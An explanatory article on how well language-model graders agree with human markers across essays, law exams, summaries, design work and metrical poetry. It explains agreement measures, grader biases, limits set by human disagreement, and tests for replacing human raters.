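# How reliably language models grade creative and technical work, compared with people

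## How does a model grade, and how is it compared with people?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to write replies to written instructions. Teachers and researchers have used language models to mark essays, proofs, code, law exams, stories and poems. AI developers also use them to score the output of other language models, because there is too much of it for people to read. A language model used in these ways is a *model grader*, also called an "LLM-as-a-judge" or "autograder" in much of the literature. It receives the work and some instructions, and returns a score, a verdict such as pass or fail, or a preference for one work over another.

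Researchers check a model's marks by having people mark a sample of the same works and comparing the two sets. The human marks are called the *human reference*. The same grader can look reliable by one of the several methods of comparison and unreliable by another.

### One act of grading

In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) built a model grader for German law exams, in which candidates read the facts of a dispute and write a full legal solution. Their main grader was GPT-5.4-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model from March 2026. For each exam answer, they gave the model the exam task, a reference solution by a legal expert, the candidate's solution, and instructions containing a *rubric* (written criteria for awarding marks). They did not tell it whether the solution came from a student, a student with AI help, or another language model.

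The rubric has ten headings, including whether the result is right, whether the solution finds all the legal issues, how well it ties the facts to each legal requirement, and whether the language and formalities are correct. The seven headings that follow the steps of the legal argument carry 90 of the 100 points. The model returns a score for each heading in a fixed, machine-readable format, and the software prompts it again if a reply breaks the format. The scores add up to a mark out of 100, which a conversion table turns into a grade on the German scale of 0 to 18. A candidate needs 4 grade points, or 50 raw points, to pass.

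A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on all the text before it. The mark is part of the reply, so it can be affected by what the model writes first. The grading prompts published in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) ask for a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10, so the rating can depend on the explanation. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) instead capped replies at 100 tokens, which left little room for anything but the scores. Marks can also vary between runs. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one, and at higher temperatures the same essay can get a different mark when it is graded again.

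A model can score one work at a time or choose between two. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) expresses scoring as $y = \mathrm{LLM}(I, Q, R)$, where $I$ is the instruction, $Q$ the question and $R$ the response, and *pairwise comparison* as $y = \mathrm{LLM}(I, Q, R_1, R_2)$. Comparison can reveal small differences that two separate scores would miss. But comparing every pair takes many more judgements, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of works. Models also often favour whichever answer comes first. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran each comparison twice with the order reversed, counted a win only if the same answer won both times, and called everything else a tie.

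A reference solution makes a model's grading much more accurate where answers are right or wrong. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. In one example, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately but accepted a mistake in the answer it was grading. When they had GPT-4 solve each question first and added its solution to the grading prompt as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20.

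Even the choice of scale affects how closely models agree with people. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the same 150 items on 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 scales. Models and people agreed most on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale, even though all three allowed fractions and so could in principle carry the same information.

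### From essay scoring to chat comparisons

Computer programs marked essays long before language models could. Programs such as e-rater, whose second version Yigal Attali and Jill Burstein described in 2006, measured features of an essay and combined them using weights fitted to human scores. In 2012 the Hewlett Foundation released a collection of student essays with expert marks for a public competition, the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP). Researchers still test model graders on this collection, which Nkoyo, Ijezue and colleagues (2025) report in *Advances in Auto-Grading with Large Language Models* contains 17,043 essays on eight prompts. Sunkavalli points out that researchers still usually test language models as essay markers the way they tested earlier programs, by calculating a correlation or a weighted kappa against human scores.

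A 2023 study of chatbots made model grading popular outside education. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-part questions, called MT-Bench, covering writing, role play, maths, coding and other subjects. They collected answers from six models and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, say which of two answers was better, which gave about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 agreed with the human vote 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

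Those percentages leave out ties. With ties counted, including cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Many of the comparisons were also easy, because the six models ranged from GPT-4 down to the much weaker LLaMA-13B. GPT-4 and the human voters agreed about 70% of the time when two models were close in quality, and nearly always when they were far apart. The study supports the claim that GPT-4 picked the better of two chat answers about as well as a graduate student did, but it is much weaker evidence that a model can make fine distinctions in marks, such as giving an essay 62 rather than 55.

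### Two graders with perfect correlations

Suppose people have given five essays the marks 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. Grader A marks each one 15 points higher, giving 55, 65, 75, 85 and 95. Grader B gives 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70.

Grader A is lenient. *Severity* is a grader's steady tendency to mark lower than the human reference, and leniency is its opposite. The marks A gives show *inflation*: they are higher than the works earn from people. Grader B is neither severe nor lenient, since its average is 60, exactly the human average. What B shows is *compression*, the use of too narrow a range, so that weak work goes up and strong work comes down. (B does inflate the two weakest essays. It takes the same number of points back from the two strongest.)

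The commonest measure of agreement, the Pearson correlation, does not register either fault. Write $x_i$ for the human marks, $y_i$ for the grader's marks, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for their averages:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}}$$

The formula subtracts each grader's average, which removes any constant offset, and divides by each grader's spread, which removes any uniform stretching or squeezing. The result measures how closely the points lie to a rising straight line. A's marks are $x + 15$ and B's are $30 + 0.5x$, which are both rising straight lines, so both graders score a perfect 1.

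Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, discards more still. It replaces each mark by its place in the order, and where there are no tied marks it comes to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of work $i$ and $n$ is the number of works. It is 1 whenever the order is right, however odd the marks. A grader that gave 40, 41, 42, 43 and 80 would have a Spearman correlation of 1 and a Pearson correlation of about 0.75. For choosing a prize-winner, or for ranking AI systems, the order may be all that anybody needs.

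Both correlations also depend on how much the works vary in quality. If all five essays deserved between 58 and 62, errors of two points would be enough to change their order, and even a careful grader would have low correlations. For this reason, *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, treats agreement within a narrow band of scores as uninformative and balances its sample to cover the full scale.

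The size of the errors needs a separate measure. The mean absolute error is the average distance between the two marks, ignoring direction:

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |y_i - x_i|$$

For A it is 15 points and for B it is 6. Because the formula drops the signs, a grader 15 points too harsh would get the same result as A. Keeping the signs gives the mean signed difference, $\bar y - \bar x$, which measures severity directly and is +15 for A and 0 for B. It is better to report both numbers, as *M-GATE* does, because the signed difference alone would make B look perfect. To identify compression, one also has to compare the spread of the two sets of marks (B's standard deviation is half the human one) or look at the errors separately for weak and strong work.

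Suppose an essay needs 50 to pass and 75 for a distinction. People pass four of the five essays and award one distinction. Grader A passes all five and awards three distinctions. Grader B also passes all five, because it raises the failing mark of 40 to 50, but it awards no distinctions, because it lowers the best essay's mark from 80 to 70. Subtracting 15 from each of Grader A's marks would correct them, but Grader B's marks can't be corrected by adding or subtracting the same amount from each.

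Models whose marks correlate about equally well with human marks can still differ widely in how harshly they grade. Sunkavalli had twelve models, from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen, mark 977 Brazilian practice essays for the national school-leaving exam on a scale of 0 to 1000. Their correlations with the human marks all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, so a school choosing by correlation might have chosen any of them. But their average marks ranged from 30 points above the human average (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 below it (Claude Sonnet 4.6). With the pass mark set at 600, 56% of all the essays passed with the human graders but failed with Amazon's Nova Lite, a cheap model with a correlation of 0.47.

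### Correcting for chance

When the output is a verdict, the obvious measure is the percentage of cases in which grader and human agree. In the example, A and B each agree with people on pass or fail for four essays out of five, or 80%. But A and B pass everybody, and somebody who passed every essay unread would do just as well. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

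Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two graders kept their own proportions of passes and fails but assigned them at random. People pass 80% of the essays and A passes 100%, so $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 0.8, and kappa is 0.

For marks on a scale, plain kappa is too strict, since it treats 60 against 65 as just as bad a disagreement as 60 against 95. *Quadratic weighted kappa* counts each disagreement by the square of its size:

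$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average of $(y_i - x_i)^2$, the squared gap between the two marks for the same work. $D_e$ is the average squared gap to expect if somebody shuffled the grader's marks among the works. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than shuffling. For A, the average squared disagreement is 225, and shuffling would give 625, so kappa is 1 − 225/625 = 0.64. For B, the average is 50 and shuffling would give 250, so kappa is 0.80.

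So weighted kappa, unlike either correlation, falls when a grader inflates or compresses marks, but it doesn't show which fault lowered it. For example, a Grader C might use the same five marks as the people but swap two pairs of neighbours: 50, 40, 60, 80, 70. Its average and spread would match theirs but its order would be wrong, and its weighted kappa would be 0.80, the same as Grader B's.

| | People | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
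|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 55, 65, 75, 85, 95 | 50, 55, 60, 65, 70 | 50, 40, 60, 80, 70 |
| Pearson correlation | – | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Rank correlation | – | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Mean signed difference | – | +15 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | – | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | – | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Passes (50 and over) | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Distinctions (75 and over) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

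C awards the right number of passes and distinctions, to the wrong essays.

The same ambiguity appears in Sunkavalli's data. Claude Opus 4.5 marked 127 points below the human average and Nova 2 Lite only 23 below, yet Opus had the slightly higher weighted kappa, 0.36 against 0.33. The intraclass correlation, which Li and colleagues prefer because it also drops when a grader is off by a constant, has the same limitation. It is 0.69 for A and 0.83 for both B and C.

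Kappa can also be very low when nearly all the scores are the same, even if the graders rarely disagree. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, two annotators gave identical scores for the form of a summary in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point, yet their weighted kappa was −0.11. Because the scores varied so little, shuffling them would have produced about as much agreement, and the few differences determined the result. A low kappa on work of uniformly high quality may therefore be very weak evidence that the graders are unreliable.

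In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) repeated the 2023 MT-Bench comparison with 21 models, including the strongest of April 2026, with the models' built-in reasoning switched off. Agreement with people was 79% to 85%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. They conclude that raw percentages greatly overstate what model graders can do. But the correction for chance cannot explain the whole gap. With chance agreement at one third, the figure they use, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. A likelier explanation is that their percentages leave out ties, while their kappas apparently include them. A kappa of 0.51 corresponds to a raw agreement of about 67%, almost the same as Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 when they counted ties.

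No single number covers everything, then, and some studies combine several. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) first requires a model to reach a threshold correlation with the human consensus, and then checks whether its kappa lies within one standard deviation of the average kappa among the human annotators. Nagl and colleagues checked their law-exam grader on 45 solutions, each of which three people had marked without knowing who wrote it. The Pearson correlation with the average human mark was 0.76, kappa for pass or fail was 0.60, the mean absolute error was 10.8 points out of 100, and the mean signed difference was −0.01. GPT-5.4-mini was therefore neither harsh nor generous overall, but it was typically some eleven points away from the human average on any one paper, which is plenty to move a borderline candidate across the pass mark. (The three human marks for one paper were on average 23.9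 points apart from highest to lowest.)

Such reports are less common than they should be. Nkoyo and colleagues surveyed 30 studies of grading with language models. They list the measures used as several kinds of kappa and correlation, Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa for more than two graders), accuracy, the F1 score (a measure of correct classification) and win rates. The list does not include the mean signed difference or the mean absolute error.

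### Compression, halo, consistency and validity

Models can appear to compress marks even when they don't, because human marks are partly luck. The essays with the highest marks are disproportionately those that were marked by a generous reader. Any second reader, human or machine, will tend to mark them lower and the bottom essays higher, an effect called regression to the mean. Sunkavalli avoided this problem by using ASAP essays that two trained people had each marked, sorting the essays by the first person's marks and comparing the models' marks with the second person's. On that test, compression was present in two of the four essay sets, absent in one, and reversed in the last.

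A *halo* is an overall impression that affects the marks for separate qualities, as when fluent prose raises a law student's score for legal knowledge. The evidence for a halo is the correlation between a grader's sub-scores that remains after a statistical model has accounted for the real differences between the works. Correlation without that adjustment is not enough, because people who know the law well often also write well. Comparing total marks will not reveal a halo either.

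*Consistency* is whether a grader gives the same work the same mark again. It is easy to test because it needs no human marks, but it can be mistaken for accuracy. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, repeated its verdicts almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. Yet it chose the answer in one of the two positions on the page about 69% of the time, although each answer appeared equally often in both, so it was repeating a bias. Averaging several marks from one model doesn't remove its tendency to mark too high or too low. Sunkavalli found that one or two readings per essay were enough for a stable score. Even with three readings averaged, the best model was further from the human marks than a second trained person was on three of the four ASAP essay sets.

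*Validity* is whether a mark reflects the quality it is meant to measure, and agreement with people is only indirect evidence of it. On MT-Bench, where the human votes express preferences, Norman and colleagues found little difference between GPT-4o, from 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, with kappas of 0.45 and 0.49. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 comparisons in which one answer is objectively correct, GPT-4o scored 0.31 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.88.

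## Which people is the model compared with?

The measures described so far all take the human marks as given. But different groups of people can mark the same works very differently, so a model grader may agree well with one group and not at all with another.

### One set of summaries, two panels

In 2021, Alexander Fabbri and colleagues released SummEval, a collection of 1,600 summaries produced by having 16 programs each summarise the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) scored every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Fabbri and colleagues published the experts' and crowdworkers' scores separately, and reported almost no correlation between the two groups' averages.

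Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had six models score the same summaries and compared their scores with each panel. The models were all from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which dates from 2024, and ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). These are the Pearson correlations for the largest model and for the people:

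| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with experts | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Model with crowd | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Experts with crowd | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| One expert with the other experts | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| One crowdworker with the other crowdworkers | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest model to 0.55 for the largest, while the correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. A weak model therefore doesn't explain the gap between the first two rows. The experts predicted the crowd's scores no better than the model did. Each crowdworker agreed fairly well with the other four, so they weren't clicking at random.

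The crowdworkers' scores seem to have partly reflected the article being summarized, and hardly at all the differences between the sixteen summaries of it. The program that wrote the summary accounts for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, which is what chance would produce. The article accounts for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's scores, compared with about 6% by chance. Fabbri and colleagues had noticed a halo effect in the crowd's scores, but Narayanan found it too weak to explain the result, because even the two panels' overall scores had a correlation of only 0.07.

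The cause is unknown. It may not be expertise, because the panels also worked differently. The experts scored everything twice and could see one another's first scores the second time, while the crowdworkers scored once and alone. The result also comes from a single dataset, and Narayanan tested one family of fairly old models with one prompt. Few other datasets would allow the same check. Of the 13 resources Narayanan examined, only SummEval allowed it at the level of single works. The two DICES datasets also have fully separate panels, but all their responses come from one model, so there are no systems to compare.

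A paper could report models' "agreement with humans" using the merged panels or the experts alone, and the two figures can differ widely. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used the same summaries and estimated each one's quality from the scores, adjusting for how severe each rater was. With seven open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters as graders, the rank correlation between the models' estimates and the human ones was 0.41 with all eight people included and 0.69 with only the experts.

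### The ceiling that disagreement sets

People on the same panel also disagree with one another, and this limits how well any grader can match their average. Suppose each person's mark is the sum of a quality that the whole panel perceives and an error of that person's own. Let $V_T$ be the variance of the shared part and $V_E$ the variance of the errors. The reliability of a single rater is the share of the variance in one person's marks that comes from the shared part:

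$$R_1 = \frac{V_T}{V_T + V_E}$$

In practice, researchers estimate it from the correlation between two people's marks. Averaging the marks of $k$ people leaves the shared part as it was but, if the errors are independent, divides their variance by $k$. The reliability of the panel's average is therefore

$$R_k = \frac{V_T}{V_T + V_E/k} = \frac{kR_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}$$

A perfect grader would return exactly the shared part. The covariance between its marks and the panel's average would be $V_T$, so the correlation between them would be

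$$\frac{V_T}{\sqrt{V_T\,(V_T + V_E/k)}} = \sqrt{R_k}$$

and no grader can be expected to do better than that. For the coherence scores of the SummEval experts, $R_1$ is 0.559. With three experts, $R_3 = (3 \times 0.559)/(1 + 2 \times 0.559) = 0.79$, and the ceiling is $\sqrt{0.79} = 0.89$. With a single expert the ceiling would be 0.75, and with ten it would be 0.96. The largest Qwen model's correlation of 0.57 is well short of 0.89, so disagreement among the experts excuses only a small part of its shortfall.

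Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, extends the calculation to cases where some works have more ratings than others or provoke more disagreement, and recommends at least 50 works with at least three ratings each. (*Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives a similar limit.) The theory also predicts that the correlation between two similar panels should be $R_k$, which Cumlin tested by splitting the raters of existing datasets into two halves. The predicted and actual correlations were both 0.73 for a set of film ratings, and were 0.26 and 0.30 for a set of ratings of synthetic speech. For the speech ratings, even a perfect grader's expected correlation with either half was therefore only a little over 0.5.

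On other tasks the ceiling hardly matters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 model-written responses, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. The ceiling there is above 0.99, so noise in the human ratings can't explain a model grader's disagreement with them.

The formula is valid only if errors are independent, but the SummEval experts could see one another's scores before settling their own. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. If some of that rise came from experts deferring to each other, the ceiling of 0.89 overstates how well a grader could match three experts who worked separately.

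### A reliable panel can measure the wrong thing

The crowdworkers' average coherence score has a reliability of 0.83, slightly higher than the experts' 0.79. If both panels had been measuring the same quality, their averages should have had a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.79 \times 0.83} = 0.81$, but the actual correlation was 0.04. Both panels would have passed a reliability check, because it only tests whether the members of a panel agree with each other. Human graders, like models, can give consistent scores that aren't valid.

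People can also base their ratings on something other than the work. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 162 people each used one of six models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 or from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. They first read a page that described their model correctly, or as a stronger or weaker one. Before using the model, those who expected a stronger one rated its intelligence higher than those who expected a weaker one (5.46 out of 7, against 4.79), and after three tasks the gap was smaller but still there. The quality of people's work depended on which model they actually had. Their opinion of the model changed according to whether it had met their expectations, and the change had no significant relation to the quality of the work. People were rating a model after a whole session, so these results are only indirect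 evidence about how people mark a single essay or story. GPT-5 also scored the work, though its scores agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

Similar problems arise with creative writing. Amateur readers have ranked poems in the reverse of the expected order, and non-experts have preferred stories written by AI. In 1982, the psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed a standard for choosing judges, called the consensual assessment technique. According to *DesignTaste* (2026), it says that judges should know the field and work independently. SummEval's experts knew the field, but they did not work independently in their second round.

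### Is disagreement error or taste?

The ceiling calculation counts all disagreement between people as error. That is reasonable when graders are looking for mistakes in a proof, since a grader who misses one is wrong. It is harder to defend when readers disagree about whether a poem is moving.

Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, argue that much of the disagreement among professionals about creative work reflects real differences in taste, which averaging removes. They had 28 professional designers and video editors from 13 countries judge AI-made web pages, app designs, advertising images, brand images and product videos. The outputs were first ideas, mock-ups or final refinements. The professionals chose between pairs of outputs, rated each output from 1 to 5 for how well it followed the brief, how usable it was and how good it looked, and explained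 their choices in writing. They made about 15,000 judgements.

Hopkins and colleagues report that people agreed more about whether an output followed the brief than about whether it looked good. They agreed about unreadable text and broken layouts, but once an output was competent, they increasingly gave personal reasons for their judgments. One person found an advertising image "editorial and stylish", and another thought the same image looked cheap.

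Agreement also changed with the stage of the work. Kendall's W measures how similarly several people rank the same things, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. For advertising images, it rose from 0.35 at the ideas stage to 0.55 at refinement, as the professionals focused more on lettering and other details they could check. For web pages, it fell from 0.48 to 0.33. By the last stage, all four models produced acceptable pages, and the professionals chose between them mostly by preference.

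The low agreement between raters could reflect different tastes or careless marking. Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.5 in only 4 of the 60 combinations of model, stage and type of work, and below zero, which is worse than chance, in 12. These values are imprecise because there were so few raters. Some are probably low just because the outputs were similar. The average ratings for the refined web pages, for example, all lay between about 3.9 and 4.4. Having the same people judge the same work again some weeks later could help separate taste from error, because careless marks should change while real preferences stay the same. Hopkins and colleagues instead relied on the written explanations, which show that at least some of the disagreement was about taste.

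A third possibility is that people disagree because the form makes them choose one answer when they think several are reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this *rating indeterminacy*. It can arise when an instruction is ambiguous or vague, for example when raters are asked "Is this story original?" but not told what to compare it with.

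Suppose a reader answers that question for ten stories. Six are clear cases. For the other four, the reader thinks "yes" and "no" are both defensible but always writes "no". Model A gets all six clear cases right and says "yes" to the other four. Model B gets two of the clear cases wrong and says "no" to the other four. Model A matches the reader's written answers 60% of the time and Model B matches them 80% of the time. A researcher would therefore choose B, even though the reader would accept all ten of A's answers and only eight of B's.

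Guerdan and colleagues propose letting people mark every answer they consider reasonable, called a response set, instead of choosing only one. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, they found that the usual forced choices could lead researchers to pick a grader that performed up to 31% worse than the one picked with response sets. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), also separates the effect of forced choices from lapses of attention and from real differences in how people interpret a task. In its simulations, lapses usually distorted the selection of a grader less than forced choices did, because they affected all the candidate models' results in much the same way. The case study in that version was about toxic comments, so applying the method to poems or stories is an extrapolation, though it seems likely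 that people would find more than one answer reasonable at least as often there.

### Fair tests of a model grader

If disagreement is error, the panel's average is the best available estimate of the right mark, and a model should be tested on whether it comes as close to that average as another person would. Many published comparisons differ somewhat from this test. In *M-GATE*, the average of three model graders had a correlation of 0.78 with the average of three people, while single people had a correlation of 0.71 with each other. These figures aren't directly comparable, because averages contain less noise than single marks. By the formula above, the averages of two separate panels of three such people should have a correlation of about 0.88, which is higher than the models achieved.

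*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison fairer by leaving out each person in turn and measuring how well that person agrees with the median of the others. It applies this method to three earlier studies in which people and models rated code summaries, descriptions of code changes, and code readability. In each case, the best model from the original study (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4 and Mistral Large) agreed with the panel less well overall than a left-out person did. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than those earlier models.

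Models can still seem to beat people on the works that people disagree about most, partly because of how researchers pick those works. If they select works on which the raters' marks were far apart, those raters are bound to agree poorly with one another, whereas the model's marks played no part in the selection. He and colleagues checked this by replacing the model with a person whose marks had also been left out of the selection. On the disputed code summaries, that person showed the same apparent advantage in judging content as GPT-4-turbo.

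Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a rule for deciding whether a model may replace people. It needs at least three people and 50 to 100 works. For each work, the researcher leaves out each person in turn and checks whether that person's judgment or the model's is closer to those of the rest. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people on a statistical test. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some prompt. GPT-4o was among the better models. However, the rule allows for the higher cost of human marking, so a model can pass while being slightly worse than the people it replaces.

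That test was designed for panels in which everyone marks the same works, which is rare in large marking exercises. *AltRA-Test* (2026) instead swaps one person's mark for the model's on each work and measures whether agreement within the panel falls. About 100 works are often enough.

All of these tests rely on the panel's marks being valid. A model trained to imitate the SummEval crowdworkers might pass them all and still be useless for choosing between the sixteen summarising programs. Narayanan suggests first checking whether the panel's marks vary with what the researcher wants to compare. The experts' marks did, but the crowdworkers' marks did not.

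If readers disagree because their tastes differ, matching their average mark can be the wrong goal. Suppose half the readers give a story 2 out of 5 and half give it 5. A model's mark of 3.5 would match the average but no reader's mark, while a 5 would be 1.5 points off the average but match half the readers' marks. A fairer test would check whether the model's mark is one a qualified reader might give, or whether the model can predict the spread of marks or a particular reader's marks from that reader's earlier ones. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes up the last of these for product ideas, on the grounds that expert disagreement is a lasting feature of creative evaluation.

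Most creative work calls for both kinds of test. Whether a sonnet has fourteen lines is a matter of fact, and a model that miscounts them is wrong. To test how well a model judges whether the sonnet is moving, a researcher would need separate marks from several readers, and would lose the most useful information by publishing only the average.

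## Do models mark poems in strict forms too harshly?

A *fixed form* is a type of poem, such as the sonnet, with set rules of metre, rhyme, tone or length. A model that often marks correct lines as breaking these rules will grade well-made poems too low.

Some evidence suggests that models mark poems in strict forms too harshly, but it is thin. Small models from 2024 miscounted lines and syllables, so they would reject poems that kept the rules. Larger models missed many genuine rhymes. But in the two largest comparisons of how models and experts marked whole poems, the models either ignored serious faults of form or marked form much as the experts did.

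### What checking a form involves

To check a Shakespearean sonnet, a grader has to count fourteen lines and check that each has ten syllables. It then has to decide which syllables a reader would stress, and whether they fit iambic pentameter, in which unstressed and stressed syllables alternate. Poets often depart from that pattern, for example by stressing the first syllable of a line, so the grader also has to know which departures are accepted. Finally, it has to check that the line endings follow the rhyme scheme ABAB CDCD EFEF GG. Two words usually rhyme if they sound the same from the last stressed vowel onwards, however they are spelled, so "praise" rhymes with "days" but "love" doesn't rhyme with "move".

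Each character in Chinese verse is one syllable, so anyone can count syllables by eye, but the tones are harder to check. The regulated verse of the Tang dynasty (618–907) divides syllables into two classes, level and oblique, and prescribes the class for most positions in a line. The classes follow medieval pronunciation, so a reader who goes by modern Mandarin will misjudge some characters. Some Western forms depend on repetition instead. A villanelle repeats two lines, and a sestina reuses six end words in a set order. A grader can check these repetitions without knowing how the words sound.

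A language model that reads text has no direct access to sound. It receives text divided into tokens according to which sequences of letters are common. *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina, 2026), a study of rhyme in modern Greek, gives the example of *parápono* ("complaint"). Its syllables are pa-ra-po-no, but a model may receive it as par, ap and ono, which hides where the syllables begin and which one is stressed. Greek also has six ways of spelling the vowel "ee", so perfect rhymes can look quite different. A model has to learn how such words sound from what people have written about them, or from poems in which they rhyme.

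This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina cite a 2018 neural network by Thomas Haider and Jonas Kuhn that recognised rhymes in German, English and French with 97% accuracy and no explicit phonetic information. So a program can learn to recognise rhymes from spelling if it is trained for that task. General-purpose models have learned to write rhymes, but they have probably been trained much less to check other people's.

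Models are better at naming a form than these difficulties suggest. Walsh, Preus and Antoniak (2024), in *Sonnet or Not, Bot?*, tested models on a collection of more than 4,100 poems, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o identified sonnets, sestinas and pantoums (another form with repeated lines) with high accuracy. Even literary scholars make mistakes at this task. Of 15 who saw only the text, 67% correctly classified a sonnet and 53% a ballad. But a model can recognise a sonnet by its length and general manner even if several of its lines don't scan, so success at naming forms is weak evidence that a model would mark those lines correctly.

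### Two opposite errors

The same grader can be too harsh, by flagging lines that follow the form, and too lenient, by missing lines that break it.

Take an invented example, in which a model checks sonnets line by line. It wrongly flags 15% of sound lines and catches 60% of broken ones. If $b$ of the 14 lines are broken, the expected number of flags is

$$0.15(14-b) + 0.60b = 2.1 + 0.45b$$

| Broken lines | Expected flags | Flags on sound lines |
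|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 5.7 | 0.9 |
| 14 | 8.4 | 0 |

The grader raises an average of 2.1 flags on a flawless sonnet and only 5.7 on one with eight broken lines, so it is too harsh on good form and too lenient on bad form. This is compression again, here caused entirely by mistakes about individual lines. With four broken lines, the total is almost right, but more than a third of the flags are on sound lines, so a student who relied on them would rewrite lines that didn't need it.

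This grader would seem harsh in a class of skilled poets, lenient in a class of beginners, and unbiased in a class whose sonnets averaged about four broken lines. The average difference between its marks and people's marks therefore can't show whether it marks poems in strict forms too harshly. Researchers need to report the two error rates separately, and most of the studies below don't.

False alarms matter most when the pass mark is strict. Consider a grader that wrongly flags 15% of correct lines and fails any sonnet with a flagged line. If its errors on different lines are independent, a flawless sonnet has only a $0.85^{14}$, or about 10%, chance of passing.

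### Counting lines and syllables

The most direct evidence of harshness comes from an experiment on writing poems rather than marking them. In *Refining Metrical Constraints in LLM-Generated Poetry with Feedback*, Agirrezabal and Gonçalo Oliveira had two small 2024 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, write poems with a set number of lines or syllables. One of the two models, or a rule-based program called Erato, then checked each poem and sent it back for rewriting if it failed.

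The three checkers were first tested on six short poems from a collection for teaching scansion (the analysis of metre). Erato counted the syllables in a line correctly 76% of the time, Gemma 62% and Llama 25%. The sample was tiny, probably 71 lines judging by these percentages. Most of the errors were small, with Gemma off by an average of half a syllable per line and Llama by one.

But if the rule is exact, a small error is enough to fail a line. A grader that miscounted as often as Gemma would wrongly flag 38% of lines with the right number of syllables, and one that miscounted as often as Llama would flag 75%. If errors were independent, Gemma would pass only about one flawless four-line poem in seven. Erato, the rule-based program, would also be harsh, passing one in three.

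The main experiment included an even simpler task, counting lines. Each checker received 308 poems that Llama had written with 4, 7, 8 or 14 lines and no rule about syllables. Erato rejected 6 of them at the first check, Llama rejected 25 and Gemma 45. (Agirrezabal and Gonçalo Oliveira don't print these numbers, but they follow from the published totals, because every poem that Llama wrote under a syllable rule failed its first check.)

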